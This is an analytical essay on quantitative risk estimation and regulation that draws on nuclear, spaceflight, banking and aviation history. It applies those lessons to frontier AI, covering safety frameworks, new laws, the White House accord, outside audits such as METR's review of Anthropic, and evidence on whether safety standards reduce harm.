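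The managers also had more reason to want a low number, an incentive that still exists. Japanese operators now estimate the frequency of core damage at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million reactor-years. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that a strict target of 1 in a million could lead operators to adjust their results to meet it, perhaps without realising.

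NASA later recalculated the early risk using what it had learned over 30 years. Benjamin and colleagues put the recalculated risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. collectSPACE reported slightly higher figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of *Challenger*. These figures also come from a model. If they are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before that one without a loss, so either it was lucky or the recalculation is somewhat too pessimistic.

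According to Benjamin and colleagues, the recalculation also suggests that the true risk before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. The additional risk came from dangers that people did not know about or did not take seriously enough. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for such dangers, and the history of other rockets suggests that this margin should be larger for newer designs. Early flights of the Atlas rocket were about three times as risky as the known dangers implied, and those of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets about ten times. The Delta rocket had almost no such gap because it was based on an older rocket whose worst faults had already shown up.

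A frontier AI model is hard to place on this scale. As with Delta, developers usually build each model much like the last one, but the danger comes from its new abilities. If a developer calculated a risk of 1 in 1,000 and applied the margins from spaceflight, its adjusted estimate could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

### Daily losses at banks

Banks' forecasts are much easier to check because banks make one every trading day. The forecast, called "value at risk", is a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. At a 99% confidence level, losses should exceed it on 1% of the year's 252 or so trading days, which Jorion works out as two or three days.

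In 2007, as the American mortgage market was collapsing, UBS reported 16 days on which its losses exceeded its value-at-risk limit, and Credit Suisse reported seven, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. If UBS's limit had been right and the days independent, a year with 16 or more would occur about once in 100 million years. Merrill Lynch said its figure had "significantly underestimated actual losses", as *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reported. Campbell wrote in *The risk of value-at-risk* that breaches "soared" at the world's leading banks in 2008.

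The 16 breaches were UBS's first since 1998. A 99% limit should have produced about 22 over those nine years, so on average UBS's limit was, if anything, slightly too high. But it was far too high for most of the period and then, within a few months, far too low, when the bank most needed an accurate limit. An average over many years can hide this kind of error, so a regulator that checked only the average would have found nothing wrong.

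Even a value-at-risk limit that works as intended may not warn of a bank's collapse or the size of its losses. Bear Stearns reported 10 breaches of a 95% limit in 2007, when 12 or 13 a year would be normal, and it collapsed the following March. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that regulators could not use breaches to predict which banks would fail. Value at risk estimates how often a loss will pass a certain size, but not how far past it the loss will go. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007.

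### What the estimates were good for

The nuclear studies were more useful for finding weak points than for predicting how often accidents would happen. Before 1975, regulators worried mostly about a break in a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study found that a small break could matter more, and drew attention to human error and common-cause failures. Siu and colleagues describe many plant changes that followed from this and later studies. Lochbaum quotes Robert Bernero, an NRC official, as saying in 1983 that the industry had got "hung up" on using such studies to meet safety goals and neglected their practical findings, which had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

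Engineers now use the studies to rank a plant's safety systems. Johnson's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* describes one common measure, which is how much the total risk would rise if a system were not there. In the earlier example, a reactor's two emergency cooling channels fail together about once in a million attempts. With only one channel, cooling would fail once in 10,000, so removing a channel makes this accident 100 times as likely. If the estimate of how often the reactor needs emergency cooling is wrong by a factor of ten, the total is wrong by the same factor, but the ratio doesn't change.

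Siu and colleagues consider estimates of how a change to a plant affects its risk more reliable than estimates of its total risk, because errors common to the "before" and "after" figures mostly cancel out.

Errors that affect only some accident sequences do not cancel out when the sequences are ranked. If shared causes accounted for 10% of each cooling channel's failures instead of 1%, removing a channel would make the accident only about 10 times as likely. Lochbaum found a real case at two plants with the same pipes. The small pipe break was the fifth most likely route to core damage in Callaway's study but the eighteenth in Wolf Creek's, so an owner using these lists to choose what to fix would have had very different priorities at each plant. A ranking can therefore help identify weak points to examine, but it is a poor reason to ignore everything lower down.

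An estimate of risk can't include a danger nobody has thought of. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle hardly became safer during its first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. Large improvements came only after accidents had made those sources obvious. By the end of the programme, NASA had cut the risk almost tenfold.

Estimates were most accurate for the parts of a system. NRC studies found that the failure rates plants had assumed for components such as pumps were generally consistent with the rates in operation. Siu and colleagues explain that pumps, unlike whole plants, are nearly interchangeable, so engineers can count many failures. They also mention that some early expert estimates of how often plants would suffer the faults that start accidents turned out to be too high.

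### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

The main attempts to quantify AI risk divide an accident into parts, as the nuclear industry does, but lack records of how often each part occurs. For example, Murray and colleagues' models of AI-assisted cyberattacks multiply four factors, including the number of attackers. The estimates for these factors come mostly from experts or from language models used in their place.

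Uncertainty grows quickly when such estimates are multiplied. Suppose the experts' estimate of each of the four factors could be up to three times too high or too low. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will be uncertain by a factor of about nine. With an estimate of $52 million in yearly damage, the true figure could then be anywhere from about $6 million to $470 million. If all four errors go the same way, perhaps because every expert underestimates how fast criminals adopt AI, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81.

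*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tested one part of this method in a small pilot. Experts used information from the cybersecurity test Cybench to estimate probabilities for a risk scenario. The researchers found the approach promising but in need of improvement. The pilot is reasonable evidence that experts can translate test results into probabilities, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are right.

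The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about biology in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

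One part of that forecast has already proved wrong. The median expert did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests soon showed that a model released in April 2025 had done so. The more important part, the yearly risk of such an epidemic, is much harder to check, because ten years without one would be likely even if the risk were high. The chance is 86% if the true risk is 1.5% a year, and 97% if it is 0.3%. The comparison of risk with and without safeguards may be the most useful result, for the same reason that rankings were useful in nuclear power. An expert who overestimates the risk of epidemics in general will probably do so in both cases, so the error should affect the comparison less.

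*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader procedure, in which assessors work through a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A tool then combines the results into a report card. With so little data, precise figures would imply more certainty than bands do. The written assumptions may matter more, because they let two assessors who disagree find the source of their disagreement, which was hard to do with Callaway and Wolf Creek. But the procedure has no record of correct forecasts yet, and its combined results depend on the same kind of judgement.

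### When advanced AI will arrive

Any estimate of harm over the next few decades also depends on how soon AI becomes much more capable, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on the panel said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

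These dates are for different milestones. The panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century, and AI might master AI research long before it masters law and accounting. The panel also answered in April and May, before several months of rapid progress. But the different milestones explain only part of the gap, because the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is, if anything, a harder milestone than the panel's.

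The arrival date strongly affects the estimated risk. Suppose that AI of this kind would create a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year after it arrives. If it arrives at the end of 2027, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2050 is about 21%. If it arrives at the end of 2050, the chance by then is zero. Two people who agree on how dangerous the technology is could therefore report very different risks because they expect it to arrive at different times.

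### Whether policy should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgement, which they think deserves little weight here.

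In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't settle who is right, because forecasters get too little practice with rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The result fits the second forecaster better, but if the first were right, there would still have been a 37% chance of no disasters.

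Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels. For example, requiring companies to report incidents is worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or close to zero.

The usual reply, which Campos and colleagues make about developers, is that a decision made without a number still implies one. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage. On average it pays for itself if:

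1/2 × chance of attack × $100 billion > $50 million

The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000. A government that judges the safeguard by its average costs and benefits and rejects it is acting as if the chance is lower, whether or not anyone writes that down. Similarly, a government that follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to adopt only policies that would be worthwhile at negligible risk is acting as if the risk is too low to justify anything more expensive.

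The reply is correct but proves less than it seems to, because the decision implies only that the chance is above or below 1 in 1,000. Nobody needs a precise figure for that. If careful estimates run from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, the safeguard is worthwhile under all of them. But given the record of other industries, the estimates could easily run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and then the calculation can't show whether the safeguard is worthwhile. Averaging the estimates would hide that. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for extinction, where the estimates are furthest apart and the stakes make almost any safeguard look worthwhile. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, where people can count incidents and losses.

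### What would settle it

Estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe by waiting for catastrophes would take far too long. By the 3/N rule, showing that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and AI would change within a year. Researchers can instead test the parts of an estimate, as the NRC did with pumps.

A developer that releases a model could publish forecasts of how many criminal groups will use AI over the next year, how often their attacks will succeed and how much each success will cost. Each forecast would include a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. An outside body would then collect the results, including those from quiet periods and sudden surges, since UBS's limit looked reasonable on average. If about 90% of the results fell inside the ranges for several generations of models, estimates of cyber risk would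 deserve a place in policy. If only half did, because AI or criminals' use of it changed quickly, developers should widen their margins or stop relying on the totals.

Independent teams could also deliberately repeat the accidental experiment at Callaway and Wolf Creek by assessing the same AI model without seeing each other's work. Estimates that differed by a factor of two or three would be consistent enough for many decisions, but if they differed by a factor of 100, a company could meet almost any numerical limit by choosing its assessor. This test could be finished in months and doesn't depend on accidents having happened, though agreement would not prove the teams right, since they might all overlook the same danger.

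## Who should set the acceptable level of risk and check it

If two competent teams can reach very different estimates of the same risk, it matters a great deal who sets the limit and who checks the estimate. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which Behrens and Özcan wrote for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compared how nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation handle this. It found that in all four industries, governments usually define the acceptable level of risk, producers have to prove that they stay within it, and government inspectors or other outsiders check. AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

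### Four industries and AI

| Industry | Who sets the acceptable level | How the producer shows safety | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National regulators, guided by international standards | Safety analyses or safety cases, kept up to date | The regulator, which can withdraw the licence |
| Food | National authorities, guided by the Codex texts | Hazard plans, records and self-monitoring | Government inspectors, and often private certifiers |
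| Medicines | Regulators, who weigh benefit against harm for each drug | Laboratory and clinical trials, then monitoring of side effects after sale | The regulator |
| Aviation | National authorities, guided by a UN agency | Technical assessments and safety cases | The authority, through repeated audits |
| Frontier AI in October 2024 | The developer | Tests that the developer chose | Government institutes and other outsiders, if the developer let them |

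Behrens and Özcan say the AI arrangement inverts normal practice. They also found that outside checks could be limited even when a company allowed them. For example, an outside group that tested OpenAI's o1 model did not have enough time to finish its work.

The comparison is persuasive about who decides, but it overstates how binding the regulators' numbers are. Behrens and Özcan describe the American target for core damage, one in 10,000 reactor-years, as something each operator must demonstrate, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it as a benchmark and does not license plants by it. They also chose industries that already had well-developed systems, so they were unlikely to find an exception. Medical devices are a partial exception because the manufacturer sets the risk criteria, though a regulator or an appointed body reviews many devices before sale.

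In October 2024, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had only answered a government's questions about their policies, and nine other companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published no comparable policy. Twelve companies now have frontier safety frameworks. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that cover frontier developers, and six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors. These changes mostly affect what developers must disclose and who may see it, but none of the governments has set an acceptable level of risk for a frontier model.

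### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that sets the limit may still let the company do much of the checking. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the new Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of these aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

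In both crashes, a false sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software relied on one sensor at a time. FAA rules forbid a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had judged that an unwanted activation of MCAS would not be catastrophic. It classed the failure as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres because it assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also extended the software to low speeds during development, and the FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not learn of this in time.

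The strict rule was therefore in force but had no effect, because the company made the judgement that determined which rule applied. An AI developer makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it decides that the model has not, the framework's strictest safeguards do not apply, however well written they are.

Some Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf while still working for the company. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure in that role. Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it, and check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before delegating work on critical new features.

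Congress kept delegation, partly because the FAA could not do all the work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A specialist who has spent three years on an aircraft's controls also understands them better than an official who sees them for a few weeks.

### Why bank supervisors withdrew one kind of model

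The Basel Committee of bank supervisors once let banks measure their own operational risk, the risk of loss from fraud, failed systems, human error and lawsuits, but later ended the practice. From the mid-2000s, a bank with its supervisor's approval could use a model it had designed itself to estimate how much capital it needed for such losses. The capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. The same standard applies to loans, but there the committee supplied the formula.

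Very large operational losses are rare, so the models had to extrapolate from scanty data, and banks did this in different ways. A supervisor who saw that one bank held half as much capital as another could not tell whether it was safer or had merely chosen a more convenient model. The committee proposed withdrawing the models in 2016 because they were too complex and their results were not comparable, and its final rules of December 2017 replaced them with a single formula:

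capital = B × ln[e − 1 + (15 × L / B)^0.8]

B is a base amount that depends on the bank's income and size of business, and L is its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. If B is €270 million and L is €18 million, the term in round brackets equals 1 and the bank needs €270 million of capital. If its losses were twice as high, it would need about €335 million.

Anyone can check this calculation, but it is cruder than a good model. If a bank installs software that will prevent half of all future fraud, its requirement hardly changes until the old losses drop out of the ten-year average. National authorities may also use B alone, in which case the bank's past losses don't affect its requirement. The committee accepted less accuracy in exchange for results that supervisors could compare.

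Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have the same weakness as the withdrawn bank models, and it is probably worse because banks had some large losses to study. A regulator that approved each developer's method separately could end up with several respectable estimates that it couldn't compare. But it would struggle to copy the committee's solution, because nobody knows of a simple quantity that tracks an AI model's danger the way income roughly tracks a bank's operational losses. The EU and California use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. That works as a rough filter, but a small model trained on virology data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels.

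The committee's less drastic approach to loans may suit AI better. It still lets banks model the risk of many loans but limits how far their models together can lower a bank's total calculated risk. Once this limit is fully in force, the total must be at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. An AI regulator could similarly let developers use their own risk models but require certain safeguards, such as a minimum level of security against theft, whatever the models showed.

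### Which parts of the work can stay with the company

The case for delegation is stronger in AI than in aviation. Frontier developers know how they trained a model and can see how customers use it. They can pay far more than a government for the few people who understand the technology, and they may release a new model before an agency has finished testing the last one. If an agency ran every test itself, it would probably do the work late and badly.

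These are good reasons to let developers produce most of the evidence, but weaker reasons to let them check it, and they are irrelevant to how much risk the public should accept. A developer's security team may know better than any official how likely it is that someone will steal the model, but it has no special knowledge of whether the benefits justify a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. The developer also receives much of the benefit, while other people bear most of the risk.

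Governments could also set a very loose limit, because they may want the tax revenue, a lead over a rival country or the model itself for military use. But voters and courts can at least challenge a limit that a government has published, whereas they have much less power over one that a company applies privately.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which scored the commitments companies had made in 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from the risk management proposal by Campos and colleagues. Scores range from 0%, for a criterion the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, for one it handles in an exemplary way. The study gives equal weight to four parts of risk management and includes the reasons for all 780 scores.

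| Part of risk management | Median company | Highest company | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. The last column is the most useful because it shows what a company could score by copying the best existing answer to each criterion. Its overall score would be 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer the most to copy. In risk analysis, copying the best existing answers would yield only 39%.

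On who sets the limit, every company scored below 25% for stating a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. The scores for checking were no better:

- Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit, and eight scored 0% for having an executive responsible for risk.
- G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework.
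- Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had held the right meetings without asking whether it reached the right answer.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression.

Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul commitments but had still not published a framework.

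Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised to share. They also scored whether a commitment existed rather than whether it was good, so a company could score well by clearly defining a threshold that was far too high.

The ranking depends on how the parts are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI because of its governance score. If governance had counted half as much as each of the other parts, OpenAI would have led by about 33% to 32%. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead, mainly because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and Campos, Murray and Papadatos, who co-wrote the study, had helped to devise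 the proposal that supplied the criteria. The researchers disclose the link with G42 and describe the benchmark as aspirational. A low score therefore means that a framework falls well short of what SaferAI thinks it should contain, and does not measure danger.

The scores are also out of date for at least one company, Anthropic. The researchers assessed its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

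Even so, published scores make it easier to see when a company weakens its promises. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, dropped them, a change that no outside body had to approve.

### Laws and promises

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of large developers | Maximum fine |
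|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
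| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |

In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice and giving its framework to the AI Office. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The code requires measurable criteria for acceptable risk but lets the developer choose them. A regulator can challenge a weak choice, which gives the EU more influence over the limit than either American state has.

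Californian law treats a framework more like a contract. The company writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The arrangement also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training if a model scores above 60% on a certain test. The fine is also small. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

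New York came closer to setting a limit. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The six participants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft have frontier safety frameworks but are not taking part. The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

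| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for those safeguards into force, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The structure resembles a bank's three lines, with an outside auditor added. If all six companies keep these promises, they will fill several of the gaps that SaferAI found. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards will be internal. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules without being able to judge whether they are strict enough. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

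### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what such auditors could achieve. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that AI automating research was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since the model's release.

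The public version of the August report stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the rate of progress is part of the test for the company's threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but a factor above two still seemed plausible to it. METR, which calculated a factor of 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

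The public wording may have been literally true, but it understated how much the research had sped up and how close the company was to its own threshold. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this without access to the private version. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

In a separate assessment of Anthropic's position in October, most of the METR staff involved judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This finding reached the public through reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but the evidence was harder to convey. Much of what Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations, and METR reported significant uncertainty among its own researchers and Anthropic's.

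Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. This is a sensible compromise where the information could help competitors, and better than a redaction readers can't see, though the public still has to trust METR on the points that matter most.

The review was useful despite the gaps. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November, five days after METR published, it said it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped, but Anthropic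 attributed the decision to its own forecasts, so the reviews may have made no difference.

METR depends on a company's cooperation, and it can embarrass the company but can't stop it from releasing a model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, doesn't need an invitation and can recommend that the regulator shut the plant.

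### Binding rules now or later

The American government currently prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised this approach when the companies signed the accord. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants legislation, called the accord only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

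People who want to wait to legislate argue that the science is too young. A test required by law in 2024 might by now be one that every model passes, and companies would still have to spend time on it instead of on better tests. SaferAI's results give this argument some support, because the best practices of 12 companies combined score only 39% for risk analysis, which leaves legislators little to copy into law. The researchers think the low scores may be natural in such a new field.

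People who want rules now reply that governments have usually waited too long. Behrens and Özcan point out that the United States had no safety law for federally owned dams until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed, and that modern drug regulation followed the thalidomide scandal. AI could cause irreversible harm the first time something goes badly wrong. Voluntary promises also matter most when competition is fierce, which is when companies find them easiest to drop.

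The history of nuclear power weakens the argument for delaying regulation until the science is settled. American regulators licensed reactors for about two decades before they could calculate the probability of an accident. Their early rules had serious gaps, as Three Mile Island showed, but the rules were binding and the government had inspectors.

Lawmakers could also avoid much of the disagreement by treating different duties separately. They don't need a better theory of neural networks to require a company to name the person who can stop a release, state its risk tolerance, give auditors access and let them publish unfavourable findings. Other industries have done such things for decades, and SaferAI found the most good practice to copy in this area. A regulator couldn't yet tell, however, whether a company was within a legal limit on the probability of catastrophe. Even with good governance,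 a company can still accept far too much risk, but a published tolerance would at least let a legislature see the number and object.

Some evidence should arrive soon that could settle whether a numerical risk limit in law would work. Such a limit would be workable if independent teams assess the same model and reach similar estimates. If their estimates are far apart, regulators who set a limit would repeat the Basel Committee's experience with operational risk, so they should rely on required safeguards instead.

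The accord will test whether voluntary checking works. The case for keeping it voluntary would be much stronger if the six companies gave their auditors full access, published criticism of themselves and delayed a profitable release because an auditor objected. If they missed deadlines or kept audits private, that would strengthen the case for requiring checks by law.

California's law allows another test. SaferAI keeps its scoring method fixed, so it can score the same companies again and compare their promises before and after the fines began in January 2026. Other things also changed over that period, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the fines. But if companies have widely changed "we will" to "we may", fining them for breaking their own rules has made the rules worse, and legislators should write the most important ones themselves.

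## Whether adopting risk management standards reduces harm

Audits, published limits and written frameworks are worthwhile only if they prevent harm. Critics of ISO 31000 and of safety cases complain that supporters have offered little evidence of this. Researchers studying factories, hospitals and oil fields have found moderate benefits for common injuries, but very little conclusive evidence on whether standards prevent disasters.

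### Why good evidence is scarce

Suppose factories with a safety certificate have three injuries a year per 100 workers, and factories without one have four. The certificate may have prevented injuries, or careful factories may have been more willing to apply. Records from before certification help separate these explanations. If the injury rate fell from 3.6 to 3.0 at the certified factories and from 4.2 to 4.0 at similar uncertified ones, the estimated effect of certification is 0.4 fewer injuries per 100 workers, not the full difference of 1.0. This method, called difference-in-differences, also removes the effect of better technology, provided the technology reached both groups. It fails if the factories that sought a certificate also hired better managers that year.

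Disasters are much harder to study because they are rare. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and a new rule halves the rate. The chance of no disaster in the next 20 years is 61% with the rule, compared with 37% if the rule had no effect. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the rule works, and the industry would have replaced much of its equipment by then.

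### Certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for the newer ISO 45001. It required certain procedures but set no maximum injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual sites. Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After matching sites and comparing changes over time, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by a further 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

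This is good evidence that a management standard can help, though the method can't rule out the effect of other improvements a site made when it sought the certificate. An outside auditor also checks certified sites, so we can't tell how much of the 20% comes from the procedures and how much from the audit.

Studies of later programmes are less encouraging. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, matched certified and uncertified workplaces in a 2021 Korean survey. The certified workplaces had more safety-friendly arrangements but did not differ significantly in injuries or deaths. Because the survey covered only one point in time, it can't show whether they had been more dangerous before certification. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* examined a scheme that pays firms as they progress. It found some evidence of fewer injuries,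 but only among certain kinds of firm, and the result was clearer when COVID-19 claims were excluded.

Simple comparisons can overstate the benefit of certification. *Enhancing OSH Performance* found lower injury rates and fewer deaths among certified organisations in a group of 100, but the same difference could also appear if safer organisations were more likely to apply.

Reviews of enterprise risk management, the company-wide approach of COSO, mostly measure company performance and value rather than harm. Zheng, B.A.M and colleagues, in *Mapping the influence of enterprise risk management*, found that it improved firms' performance, especially once a programme was mature. *Risk management and firm value* reports higher company values and steadier returns. These results give shareholders good reasons to want risk management, but they don't show that it reduces harm, because a company can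 also raise its value by shifting a danger onto other people.

### Inspections chosen at random

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because it has had an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so comparing injuries before and after these visits would overstate the effect of inspections. California's regulator also inspected some workplaces chosen at random within high-injury industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected.

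Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The study was less random than its title suggests. According to the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names, so they had to build the comparison group themselves, by industry, region and other traits. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces on the list. The department therefore rated the evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. Chance still influenced who was inspected far more than it influences who seeks a certificate, so this evidence is stronger than what most certification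 studies can offer.

### Offshore safety cases

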